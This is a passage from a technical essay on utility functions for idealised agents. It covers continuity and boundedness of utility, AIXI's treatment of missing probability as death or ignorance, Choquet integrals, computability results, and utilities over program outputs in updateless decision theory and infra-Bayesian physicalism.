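A utility function doesn't have to be continuous for a best policy to exist, since an upward jump in the limit doesn't rule one out. For example, suppose utility is 1 if the agent never presses the button and 0 if it ever does. This function jumps at the history in which the agent waits forever, but the best policy is never to press.

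When there is no best policy, Mennen suggests choosing a tiny ε at the start, picking any policy whose expected utility is within ε of the least upper bound, and following it forever. With ε = 0.001, the agent could plan to press at step 1,001. It has to stick to this plan, because if it made a new plan in this way at every step, it could still wait forever.

### Death or ignorance?

The environments in AIXI's mixture may stop producing percepts. If a history ends after 12 steps, the sum of rewards received so far is its obvious value. A utility function defined only on infinite histories assigns it no value, so a designer who replaces rewards with such a function must also decide how to interpret the probability missing from the infinite histories.

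The probabilities that a semimeasure assigns to the next percept can sum to less than one. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, since an agent that receives no further percept takes no further action. They prove that under the recursive value, death is equivalent to entering a state that gives a reward of zero forever. This zero comes from the formula, not from a designer's choice. If all rewards are negative, an agent that knows its environment will choose certain death whenever it can. If no reward is negative, it avoids certain death whenever some other action has positive value.

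AIXI doesn't know its environment, and the longer it survives, the more confident it becomes that it will survive the next step. Suppose the true environment has a 1% chance of killing the agent at every step. The mixture also includes a safe version, in which the probabilities of the percepts are scaled up to total 1. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous version against the safe one by 0.99, so after 1,000 steps they have fallen to about 0.00004 of their original value. Martin and colleagues prove that, in any computable environment, AIXI's estimate of its probability of dying at the next step tends to zero along the history it lives through. It may still believe that other actions would kill it. If it has never jumped off a cliff, it can't learn from its survival whether jumping is safe, because environments that differ only in whether the jump is fatal predict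 its history equally well.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the agent's chance of death. A program can stop printing for reasons unrelated to danger, and a program that models a robot's destruction might keep printing black camera images forever. They therefore propose a second reading, in which the missing probability represents ignorance. On this reading, a program that stops printing has failed to predict what comes next, but the world continues.

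The device described earlier prints a 0 with probability 1/2, a 1 with probability 1/4, and otherwise nothing. On the second reading, some symbol will come, but we don't know how to divide the remaining 1/4 between the two symbols, so the probability of a 1 could be anything from 1/4 to 1/2. The core of a semimeasure is the set of all probability distributions that give every event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does.

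### The worst case over the ignorance

An agent with a whole set of distributions needs a rule for combining them. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which Gustave Choquet introduced in 1954. For a utility U that is never negative and a semimeasure ν, it is

$$\oint U\, d\nu = \int_0^\infty \nu(U \ge b)\, db.$$

If no probability is missing, this is the ordinary expected utility. For the semimeasures in this theory and a bounded utility, it equals the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the core. An agent that maximises it chooses the policy whose worst-case expected utility is highest.

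Suppose a first symbol of 0 is worth 10 and a first symbol of 1 is worth 4. The utility is certain to be at least 4, and it reaches any level between 4 and 10 with probability 1/2. The integral is therefore 4 + 6 × 1/2 = 7. Giving the missing probability of 1/4 to the symbol 1 yields the same result, since 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 4 = 7. If the missing probability instead meant death with a utility of 0, the average would be 1/2 × 10 + 1/4 × 4 = 6.

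For an agent that acts over time, it helps to write the integral in terms of guaranteed minimums. Let $\underline{U}(h)$ be the greatest lower bound on the utility of all infinite histories that begin with h, and let $\underline{U}(\epsilon)$ be the bound before anything has happened. For a continuous utility,

$$\oint U\, d\nu = \underline{U}(\epsilon) + \sum_h \nu(h)\,\bigl(\underline{U}(h) - \underline{U}(h')\bigr).$$

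Here h runs over all finite histories of at least one step, h′ is h without its last step, and ν(h) is the probability of h when the agent follows its policy. The agent starts with a guaranteed minimum utility. Each step can raise this minimum but never lower it, and each increase is weighted by the probability of reaching that history.

If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the guaranteed minimum is the discounted sum of the rewards received so far, so the integral equals the recursive value. It then makes no difference whether the agent fears death or assumes the worst about what it can't predict.

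### A perilous environment

The two readings can disagree if 0 isn't a possible reward. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, described earlier, a risky action has an even chance of ending the environment before its reward arrives. On the original scale, the safe action gives a reward of 1 and the risky one gives 2. The reward at step t again has weight $2^{-t}$.

Under the death reading, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3, so the safe policy is better. Both values are twice what they were with the scaled rewards.

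The only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so under the ignorance reading the worst that can follow a missing prediction is a reward of 1 at every step, and the guaranteed minimum starts at 1. The t-th reward is 2 with probability $2^{-t}$, and when it is, the minimum rises by $2^{-t}$. The Choquet value of the risky policy is therefore 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + ... = 4/3. The safe policy is still worth 1, so the risky policy now ranks higher.

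| Treatment of the missing probability | Safe policy | Risky policy |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, with the worst case assumed | 1 | 4/3 |
| Rescaling to remove it | 1 | 2 |

The last row uses the rescaling described earlier, known as Solomonoff's normalisation. The risky action then always seems to pay 2.

The Choquet value depends on which rewards are in the list of percepts, including rewards this environment never gives. If the lowest reward in the list is some r between 0 and 1, the risky policy has value r + (2 − r)/3 = 2(1 + r)/3, so it is better than the safe policy only if r is above 1/2. If a designer adds a reward of 0 that no action in this environment can produce, the risky policy's value falls back to 2/3 and the agent chooses the safe policy.

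Under the death reading, adding the same number to every reward can change the best action. If we subtract 2 from both rewards, the safe action gives −1 and the risky one gives 0. Under the death reading, the policies are then worth −1 and 0, so the risky one is now better. The Choquet values become −1 and −2/3, in the same order as before, because the guaranteed minimum falls by the same amount as everything else.

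Neither reading is clearly right for an agent that has to act. Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism, and they suggest that a well-motivated rescaling might be better. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post about the paper, Wyeth says the result may be one line of evidence that pessimism is natural in the face of ignorance, but its implications for rationality need more study.

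### Values that a program can approximate from below

The Choquet integral is relatively easy to approximate. Wyeth and Hutter's theorem assumes that U is continuous, lower semicomputable and never negative. Under these assumptions, a policy's Choquet value is lower semicomputable if the probabilities of histories under that policy are. If the environment is lower semicomputable, so is the highest Choquet value that any policy can achieve.

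The paper only outlines the proof, but the formula with guaranteed minimums shows why it works. A program can approximate each minimum from below. To confirm that every continuation of h has utility above some fraction q, it examines longer and longer continuations. If the claim is true, each infinite continuation has a finite beginning that guarantees utility above q. By compactness, one finite length is enough for all of them, so the search ends.

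The program then puts its estimates into the formula. An estimate of ν(h) that is too low can only lower the result, because no difference in brackets is negative. Estimates of the minimums that are too low also lower the result, because the integral is an average of the minimums. (The program can ensure that these estimates never fall along a history.) Every result is therefore a lower bound, and the highest so far converges to the value. To approximate the best policy's value, the program does this for all plans of one step, then of two steps, and so on. There are finitely many plans of each length.

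A lower semicomputable utility function may have no best policy. One example is the utility 1 − 1/t for pressing the button at time t. It is lower semicomputable because a program can print 0 until the button is pressed and then print 1 − 1/t. The theorem also requires continuity, which rules this utility out.

The death reading can lose this property. The probability that a history ends at h is ν(h) minus the total probability of its one-step continuations. A program can approximate both numbers from below, but its estimate of their difference can rise and fall. This is not a problem if ending is never better than continuing, as when rewards are never negative.

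An environment that runs program n before sending its first percept shows how negative rewards break the result. If the program stops, the environment gives a reward of −1 at the first step and 0 at every later step. If the program runs forever, no percept arrives. The possible rewards are −1 and 0, and the weights are again $2^{-t}$.

| | Program n stops | Program n runs forever |
|---|---|---|
| Death reading | −1/2 | 0 |
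| Choquet value | −1/2 | −1 |

If we could approximate the death value from below, we could confirm that it is above −1/4, and so confirm that program n never stops. No program can do this for every n. With the Choquet value, a lower estimate above −3/4 confirms only that the program stops, which we can check by running it. (The theorem covers this utility if we first add 1 to make it nonnegative.)

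The theorem doesn't improve on Leike and Hutter's main positive result, as Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge. Limit computable values are already enough for a limit computable policy that is nearly optimal. An agent that updates its value after each percept normally divides by the probability of its history, and the ratio may no longer be lower semicomputable. It can avoid the division by maximising the integral over only those histories that begin with its own past, since dividing by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best.

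### Does utility have to be computable?

The theorem allows some utilities that no program can compute, since it requires only approximation from below. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* goes further and argues against treating utility as a computable function of complete worlds. The usual argument for computability is that an agent must be able to calculate with its utility. Demski replies that an agent only has to evaluate events, such as "I press the button today", and revise those evaluations as it learns more, so it never has to evaluate a complete world.

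He bases this on a theory by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, which assigns probabilities and utilities directly to events. The events don't have to be sets of complete worlds. The utilities do have to fit together. If A may or may not happen when E does, then

$$U(E) = \frac{P(E \text{ and } A)\,U(E \text{ and } A) + P(E \text{ and not } A)\,U(E \text{ and not } A)}{P(E)}.$$

Suppose utility is 1 if someone ever presses a button and 0 otherwise. Like Demski's version with utilities of 10 and −10, this isn't computable. Demski's example gives a probability of $2^{-(t+1)}$ to a first press at step t, for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never. After n steps without a press, the expected utility is

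$$\frac{2^{-(n+1)}}{2^{-(n+1)} + 1/2} = \frac{1}{1 + 2^n}.$$

The expected utility starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/3, 1/5 and 1/9. These numbers are easy to calculate even though the utility isn't computable. An agent that can press the button itself should do so at once, which guarantees a utility of 1.

This part of Demski's case doesn't depend on giving up worlds. Ordinary probability theory gives the same numbers, because the utility is still a well-defined function of infinite sequences. The example shows that expectations can be computable even when the utility isn't, which Demski says is more natural if expectations are taken as basic.

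### A computable world with an uncomputable expectation

In a review published with the post, the reviewer asks how often such a utility has computable expectations. The reviewer keeps the button but changes the distribution. Before the first step, fair coin flips determine a program in a prefix-free language. At step t, the button goes down if the program halts after exactly t steps.

We can compute the probability of a press at any step t. A machine can read at most t bits of its program in t steps, so we can run it for t steps on each of the $2^t$ strings of t bits and compute the fraction on which it halts at exactly step t. We can compute the probability of any finite sequence of presses and waits in the same way.

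But the probability that the button ever goes down is the total weight of all programs that halt. This is the halting probability Ω described earlier, also known as Chaitin's constant. No program can compute it, so the expected utility is uncomputable even though the distribution is computable.

Waiting doesn't help. Let $s_t$ be the weight of the programs that have halted by step t, which we can calculate exactly. If the button hasn't gone down by then, the probability that it ever will is

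$$\frac{\Omega - s_t}{1 - s_t}.$$

If a program could compute this to arbitrary precision for even one t, it could also compute Ω. So every conditional expectation that Demski's agent would need while waiting forever is uncomputable too.

The digits of Ω can't be compressed either. As explained earlier, the first n digits are enough to find every halting program of at most n bits. A program that contains those digits can then print the first number that none of these halting programs prints. That number has a complexity above n, so the n digits must have a complexity of at least n minus a constant. A program of k bits can therefore print at most k plus a constant correct digits of Ω.

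This example is a serious problem for the claim that expectations of events are generally easier to compute than utilities of worlds. The problem is less serious for an agent that accepts a fixed error. As t grows, $s_t$ approaches Ω, so the probability of a later press tends to zero. For any fixed tolerance, a finite table of estimates followed by zeros is therefore accurate enough, but no program can produce the right table for every tolerance.

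A computable utility would avoid the problem in this world. Suppose a first press at step t is worth $2^{-t}$ and never pressing is worth 0. The first ten steps then determine the expected utility to within a thousandth. More generally, if the utility and the distribution are both computable and there are finitely many possible percepts, a program can find a history length that determines the utility to any desired precision, then average over the histories of that length.

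An agent with a universal prior doesn't get this benefit, because its distribution isn't computable. For that agent, the "ever pressed" utility is no harder than a sum of rewards. The utility's guaranteed minimum is 0 until the press and 1 afterwards, so a program can approximate its Choquet value from below. The review's objection is therefore stronger against a computable agent than against AIXI.

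Demski doesn't expect an agent to calculate such expectations exactly. He prefers logical induction, a method of revising beliefs so that no efficient betting strategy can exploit them too easily. But he concedes that it doesn't guarantee correct beliefs about uncomputable questions, such as whether an agent will ever stop procrastinating. If delay has some benefit, as in the example with 1 − 1/t, the agent could believe at every step that it will press the button later and never do so. Demski considers this belief coherent, though he accepts that the agent's designers might strongly object to its behaviour. The reviewer doubts that we need uncomputable utilities and would rather understand the computable case first.

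### Goals that no amount of data can teach

Learnability is a separate reason to prefer continuous utilities. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, consider worlds with finitely many states and unknown probabilities of moving between them. The learner can try out actions and restart as often as it likes. A goal is learnable if some number of trials is enough to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy within ε of the best. This number may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown probabilities.

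Every continuous utility is provably learnable in this sense. By compactness, there is a number of steps H after which the rest of the history can change the utility by only a negligible amount, so the agent can use existing methods for learning over a fixed number of steps. If the utility is computable, the learner also needs only a bounded amount of computation.

"Reach the goal eventually" is neither continuous nor learnable. Suppose action α leads to the goal with a tiny probability p and otherwise changes nothing, while action β leads to an inescapable trap with the same probability. In a second world, the two actions are swapped. For any fixed number of trials, we can make p so small that the learner will almost certainly see nothing happen in either world. It then has to choose the same policy for both. Whenever that policy would reach the goal in one world, it would enter the trap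 in the other, so its probabilities of success in the two worlds add up to at most 1. In at least one world, it therefore succeeds with probability at most 1/2, although always choosing the right action would succeed with certainty.

If reaching the goal at step t is instead worth $0.99^t$, the difficulty disappears, because when p is too small for the learner to detect, even the best policy has an expected utility close to zero, and the wrong choice loses almost no expected utility. Yang and colleagues also show that a goal can be learnable without being continuous.

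## What do these results require of a utility defined on the outputs of programs?

Utility can depend on what the world's program does rather than on the agent's percepts, as Mennen proposed. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory bases every choice on a utility of this kind.

### An agent that cares about programs

Dai set out the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). The agent is an algorithm S that takes an input X, containing all its memories and observations, and returns an output Y. It also has a list of world programs $P_1, P_2, P_3, \ldots$ and preferences about how they run. A world program may run S as a subroutine. S returns the same Y in every program that calls it with X, so the agent chooses the Y whose consequences in those programs it likes best.

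In one of Dai's examples, a program gives the agent \$100, and what happens next depends on a coin flip. On heads, the agent chooses whether to pay back the \$100. On tails, the agent receives \$10,000 if a predictor concludes that it would have paid on heads. If the predictor is always right, an agent that would pay ends up with \$0 on heads and \$10,100 on tails, an average of \$5,050. An agent that would refuse has \$100 either way. Dai's agent therefore pays even when its input shows that the coin landed heads. The theory is called updateless because the agent never discards the tails run.

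In general, the utility depends on the execution histories of all the programs together, where an execution history is the complete record of a program's run. If the agent's preferences about each program don't depend on what happens in the others, Dai needs only a weight $w_i$ and a utility $u_i$ for each program. We can simplify further by looking only at what each program prints. The value of returning Y is then

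$$V(Y) = \sum_i w_i\, u_i(o_i(Y)),$$

where $o_i(Y)$ is the output of $P_i$ if S returns Y.

### Which of the earlier proofs still work

De Blanc's 2007 theorem is the closest to this setting, with the agent's output in place of the input k and a world program in place of a hypothesis. The settings differ in two ways. The updateless agent has no tested inputs, because it never discards a program, and a world program contains the agent's code, whereas de Blanc's functions receive the agent's choice from outside. Neither difference affects the short proof of the theorem, because the programs it uses can ignore the agent. For every n, there is a program that calculates its own weight w and prints an output worth at least n/w in absolute value, so it adds a term of size at least n to V(Y) for every Y.

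So if the agent applies the same unbounded computable utility to every program's output and uses universal weights, V(Y) is infinite or undefined for every Y.

De Blanc's 2009 theorem covers only utilities that depend on percepts, but its proof also works for utilities that depend on the stream of symbols a program prints, with those symbols in place of percepts. Utilities on whole execution histories need a further assumption. A program can print any computable sequence, but its possible histories are restricted because they include its search for a valuable sequence. Hänni met this difficulty when his program had to search for a happy universe.

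The results of Leike and Hutter and of Wyeth and Hutter are about semimeasures on histories of actions and percepts, so they don't apply directly to a list of programs. The compactness argument applies directly because it requires only infinite sequences of symbols from a finite set.

### A payment for either answer

Dai points out that the agent can ignore every program that its output doesn't affect. This removes the programs in the short proof, because they contribute the same amount for every Y. But payments can also depend on the agent's answer, as they did in the paired worlds that made the average difference between two options undefined.

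Let $A_n$ be a program that runs S on X and yields utility $2^n$ if the answer is 1 and zero if it is 0. Let $B_n$ yield utility $2^n$ if the answer is 0 and zero if it is 1. Suppose each program encodes n as n ones followed by a zero, so that $A_n$ has a + n bits and $B_n$ has b + n bits, for some constants a and b. Then $A_n$ has weight $2^{-a-n}$ and adds $2^{-a}$ to the value of answering 1, for every n, so that value is infinite. The value of answering 0 is infinite for the same reason, so the difference between the two values is undefined.

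Here is the value of answering 1 under this arrangement and three others. Replacing a with b gives the value of answering 0.

| Weight of $A_n$ | Payment | Value of answering 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $2^{-a-n}$ | $2^n$ | infinite |
| $2^{-a}/n^2$ (a shorter code for n) | $2^n$ | infinite |
| $2^{-a-n}$ | $2^n$, but never more than $2^k$ | $(k+1)\,2^{-a}$ |
| $2^{-a-2n}$ | $2^n$ | $2^{-a}$ |

In the last two rows the agent can choose, and it answers 1 if a is less than b. The size of the cap doesn't affect the ratio of the two answers' values. If the programs in the B family are one bit longer, answering 1 is worth exactly twice as much as answering 0. A bounded utility therefore gives the agent a definite preference here, but that preference comes entirely from the programming language.

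### How much can each program be worth?

Let $M_i$ be the largest absolute value that $u_i$ takes on any possible output of $P_i$. If

$$\sum_i w_i M_i$$

is finite, then V(Y) is finite for every Y and doesn't depend on the order of the programs. The sum also limits how much the agent loses by looking at only the first N programs, since the rest can change V(Y) by at most the remaining terms.

If every $M_i$ is finite, the condition is also necessary for V to converge in every order on every conceivable list of outputs. For each program, we can pick an output whose utility has an absolute value of at least $M_i/2$. The absolute values of the terms for these outputs add up to at least half the sum above, so if that sum is infinite, V can't converge in every order for them.

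With universal weights, the condition is stricter than it seems. It fails even if a designer who wants longer programs to matter more sets $M_i$ to just the length of $P_i$ in bits. Some programs read a number k in the self-delimiting code and then read k further bits, which they ignore. There are $2^k$ of these programs for each k, with a total weight of about $2^{-c}/k^2$ for some constant c. Each is more than k bits long, so together they add more than about $2^{-c}/k$ to the sum. The sum is therefore infinite, because the series $\sum 1/k$ diverges.

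Making the caps rise more slowly doesn't help if a program can calculate them. Some programs read a number $m$, calculate the first length $k$ at which the cap reaches $2^m$, and then read $k$ bits. Their total weight is about $2^{-c}/m^2$ for a new constant $c$, and each has a cap of at least $2^m$. So a computable cap that depends only on program length and never falls as length increases has to be bounded.

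The caps can still be unbounded if very few programs have high ones. For example, the designer could choose one program of each length ℓ, give it a cap of $2^{\ell/2}$, and give all others a cap of 1. The chosen programs then add at most the sum of $2^{-\ell/2}$ to the expected utility, which is finite. But each chosen program has variants that do the same thing with an extra idle instruction. The agent would care far more about events in the chosen program than about the same events in its variants.

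### Weights as degrees of caring

In another post, *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai considers four meanings for the weight of a possible world. It could be the probability that this world is the only real one. If all possible worlds are real, it could be the probability that the agent is in this one. It could measure how real the world is, or how much the agent cares about it.

Dai objects that all four readings are arbitrary. A prior should describe total ignorance, but a universal prior contains information about which universal machine defines it, and it's unclear where that information came from. He leans towards the last reading because people may have arbitrary values, but concedes that this may just add another hard problem to the existing ones about values.

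If the weights measure how much the agent cares about each program, only the product $w_i u_i$ affects its choices. A program with weight $2^{-10}$ and utility $2^{10}$ counts as much as one with weight $4^{-10}$ and utility $4^{10}$. The results therefore constrain the weights and utilities jointly, and when the sum diverges, there is no separate fact about whether the weights fall too slowly or the utilities rise too fast.

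This removes the earlier objection to dividing each world's weight by the largest utility available there in order to escape de Blanc's theorem. Two agents who do this with different utilities now differ only in what they want, and no longer disagree about the facts.

The escape still has a drawback, because the agent no longer applies one utility to the outputs of every program. Suppose two worlds have equally long programs, and in each the agent can save a billion people or nobody. The second world also has a button that would save $10^{18}$ people. The agent divides the weight of the first world by $10^9$ and the weight of the second by $10^{18}$. It therefore cares a billion times less about saving the same billion people in the second world, only because that world has the button.

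A reader of Dai's post asked why an agent that is free to choose its weights shouldn't care only about worlds where everything turns out well. Dai replied that the reader presumably does care about other worlds, and that people don't set all their utilities to infinity either. The weights that make V converge have the opposite effect to wishful thinking, because they give less weight to the worlds where the most is at stake.

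An agent with weights of this kind still has reason to learn from evidence, as Dai's example of an urn with five red and five white balls shows. A world program draws the balls in some order and calls the agent's program S before each draw to get a probability of red. The agent cares equally about all the orders. Suppose the first ball is red. S receives that record only in the orders that start with red, and the second ball is also red in 4/9 of those. The agent therefore gets the best average score by answering 4/9, which is the same answer that updating would give.

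### Utilities on all outputs together

An agent might want $P_1$ and $P_2$ to print different symbols but not care which program prints which. No weighted sum of separate utilities can express this preference, but Dai's general form can.

Suppose each program prints one of finitely many symbols. The outputs of $P_1, P_2, P_3, \ldots$ form an infinite sequence, like a sequence of percepts but indexed by program number instead of time. By compactness, a continuous utility on these sequences is bounded, and for every $ε > 0$ there is an $N$ such that the programs after the first $N$ can't change the utility by more than $ε$. For example, if $w_i = 2^{-i}$ and every $u_i$ lies between 0 and 1, the first ten programs determine $V$ to within a thousandth.

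The same holds for whole execution histories if each step of a run adds one of finitely many symbols to the record. Utility then depends, to within ε, only on the first N steps of the first N programs.

An agent with a continuous utility therefore can't care equally about infinitely many programs. If changing any one program's output from 0 to 1 raised utility by the same amount, the outputs of finitely many programs would never be enough to approximate the utility. A designer who wants impartiality could use the long-run fraction of programs that print 1. This fraction is bounded, but it isn't defined for every sequence of outputs, and it can change if we list the programs in a different order. An agent whose answer affects only finitely many programs couldn't change it.

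As with percepts, the bound can fail if a program can print infinitely many different symbols.

### Programs that never finish

Some world programs never print anything, and we can treat their output as one more symbol, a blank. No program can then calculate the full list of outputs, although the utility may be easy to calculate from that list.

If the utility is the total weight of the programs that halt, its value is a version of Chaitin's halting probability, which is not computable. We can still approximate such a utility by starting with a list of blank outputs and filling them in as programs halt. If printing something is never worse than printing nothing, the estimate never falls, so the utility is lower semicomputable. If printing something is never better, the estimate never rises, so the utility is upper semicomputable. If the agent wants some programs to halt and others to run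 forever, the estimate can go up and down, but it still converges if the utility is continuous, which makes the utility limit computable.

Without continuity, even this can fail. Let $P_i$ run program n on input i, and let the utility be 1 if every $P_i$ halts and 0 otherwise. This utility is bounded but not limit computable, because computing it means deciding whether program n halts on every input, which is the earlier Π2 question.

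A designer can avoid the problem by rewarding early halting. If a program that halts after t steps is worth $0.99^t$, one that is still running after 1,000 steps can add at most about 0.00004 times its weight to the expected utility. The expected utility is then computable if the weights are computable and a program can bound the total weight of the programs not yet considered. Like weighting programs by their running time, this has the drawback that anything slow to compute hardly affects the agent's choices.

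### Outputs the agent cannot calculate

The formula for V(Y) uses the true outputs of the world programs. These outputs are mathematical facts, but an agent with limited time can't work them all out. Dai assumes the agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which gives a probability distribution over execution histories for each possible Y. The agent then maximises expected utility under that distribution. He calls this a placeholder until someone finds the right way to handle mathematical uncertainty.

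With this kind of uncertainty, a single program can make the expected utility infinite. An example is a world program that searches for a contradiction in a standard system of axioms for mathematics. If it finds one after t steps, the utility is t, and if it never finds one, the utility is 0. Mathematicians believe the axioms are consistent, which would make the true utility 0. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency.

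Suppose the agent is certain of everything the axioms prove and gives some positive probability to everything they don't refute. Then it gives some probability δ > 0 to the program halting. But for every n, the axioms prove that the program doesn't halt within n steps, because the record of its first n steps is a proof. So for every n, the agent gives probability at least δ to a utility above n. The expected utility is the sum of these probabilities over all n, so it is infinite.

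The beliefs produced by logical induction, the method that Demski prefers, behave like this in the limit. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016), which introduced the method, proves that its probabilities converge and that the limit gives a positive probability to every statement the axioms don't refute. But the paper defines expectations only for quantities that provably lie between 0 and 1. To estimate such a quantity, it divides the interval into k equal parts and averages the probabilities that the quantity exceeds 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on. If k is 4 and the quantity is certain to be 0.6, it exceeds 0, 0.25 and 0.5 but not 0.75, so the estimate is 0.75. A larger k makes the error smaller. If utility in the example is 1 when the program halts and 0 otherwise, its expected value in the limit is δ.

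Bounds on utility also matter while beliefs are still converging. Suppose that after n days of thought an agent assigns probability 1/n to a program printing $2^n$ and the remaining probability to it printing 0. The agent becomes increasingly certain that the output is 0, but its expectation grows from about 102 on day 10 to about 52,000 on day 20. If every output were worth at most 100, the expectation would be at most 100/n and would shrink to zero.

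So $M_i$ has to cover every output the agent can't rule out, even if the program prints only small outputs. If the sum of the products $w_i M_i$ is finite, the total utility is bounded, and we can rescale it to lie between 0 and 1. A bound doesn't determine how the agent should assign probabilities to the consequences of an output it won't choose, which Dai also leaves to the mathematical intuition.

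### The loss function of infra-Bayesian physicalism

A later theory, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021) by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, also bases value on computations, in this case those that physical processes carry out. A hypothesis in this theory is a joint belief about the outputs of programs and the state of the physical world. It can contain a set of probability distributions, and the agent assumes the worst of them.

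A construction called the bridge transform derives from each hypothesis which facts about programs are manifest in the physical world. Roughly, the universe runs a program if one could read the program's output off the state of the world. The agent minimises a loss function, which is a utility function with the sign reversed. The loss depends on what all the programs output and on which facts about programs are manifest.

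Kosoy and Appel require only that this loss be monotonic, meaning that it never falls when fewer facts are manifest. Roughly, the more computations the universe runs, the better. Kosoy gives the example of a selfish agent whose only possible experiences are seeing a red room and seeing a green room. A universe with neither experience must be at least as bad as one with either, and a universe with both must be at least as good. Losses of 10 for neither, 6 for red, 4 for green and 1 for both would satisfy this, and they still would if the loss for both were $-10^{100}$.

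The condition comes from the bridge transform, which can establish that the universe runs a program but can never rule it out, because a closer look might always reveal some small feature that depends on the program. Suppose an agent assigned a loss of 2 to the red room and 0 to no experience at all. It couldn't rule out that an apparently empty universe contains the red room, and it assumes the worst, so it would assign that universe a loss of 2. Kosoy and Appel prove that the agent evaluates any loss function as if it were the nearest monotone one.

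Monotonicity gives the loss an upper bound but no lower bound. For given outputs of the programs, no loss can exceed that of a universe that runs nothing. Utility is therefore bounded below but unbounded above, and in de Blanc's setting, a computable utility of that kind has an expected value of plus infinity.

In the theory as published, every loss function is bounded for a simpler reason, which is that Kosoy and Appel assume finitely many programs and finitely many possible outputs. For example, three programs that each print 0 or 1 give 8 lists of outputs and 1,024 combinations of a list with a set of manifest facts, and any function on 1,024 points has a largest and a smallest value. Kosoy and Appel call finiteness a simplifying assumption and plan to drop it.

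Without it, monotonicity doesn't keep the loss bounded. Let the loss be minus the number of different programs that the universe runs. This loss is monotone but has no lower bound if there are infinitely many programs. For each m, a simplicity prior would include a hypothesis on which the universe runs at least $2^{2^m}$ different programs, with a weight of about $2^{-c}/m^2$. If the infinite theory averages over hypotheses as the finite one does, every policy has an expected loss of minus infinity.

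The theory does prevent divergence caused by repeating a computation. The loss depends on whether the universe runs a computation, and running it again makes no new facts manifest. Hänni's program, which simulates the same happy life m↑↑↑m times, therefore lowers the loss no more than simulating that life once. A program that simulates an ever-growing number of different lives could still make the loss fall without limit.

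Kosoy and Appel also discuss an agent that wants as many gliders as possible in the Game of Life. The game is a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule, and gliders are patterns that travel across it. They start with an arbitrary loss on complete histories of an infinite grid and turn it into a loss on computations as follows:

1. Find the finite patches of space and time whose contents the universe computes.
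2. For each patch, assume the worst about everything outside it.
3. Take the patch with the lowest resulting loss.

This resembles the guaranteed minimum in Wyeth and Hutter's theory, with a patch of the grid in place of a finite history. Computing more of the grid can't weaken the guarantee, so the resulting loss is monotone whatever loss the designer starts from. If the designer counts gliders, the loss has no lower limit. The theory doesn't require the loss to be continuous, but any continuous loss on these histories would be bounded by compactness, since each cell has finitely many states. For example, the designer could give gliders less weight the later and the farther away they appear, so that all the weights have a finite total.

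Kosoy and Appel note that the true list of outputs is ill-defined if some programs don't halt, but add that this turns out not to matter much. However, a loss that depends on whether particular programs halt would still be semicomputable at best.

Monotonicity also has consequences that those who proposed it find odd. Under it, the destruction of everything that matters is always the worst outcome, and adding a separate world full of suffering never makes things worse. Yet people seem able to prefer an empty world to a terrible one. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the requirement with new definitions. But without monotonicity, a loss can also rise without limit as the universe runs more programs, for example if the loss counts different lives of suffering. If gains are also unbounded, the expected loss could be undefined. Kosoy thinks that a physicalist agent's loss should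 be bounded for the same reason as any other agent's, but this has to be assumed separately.
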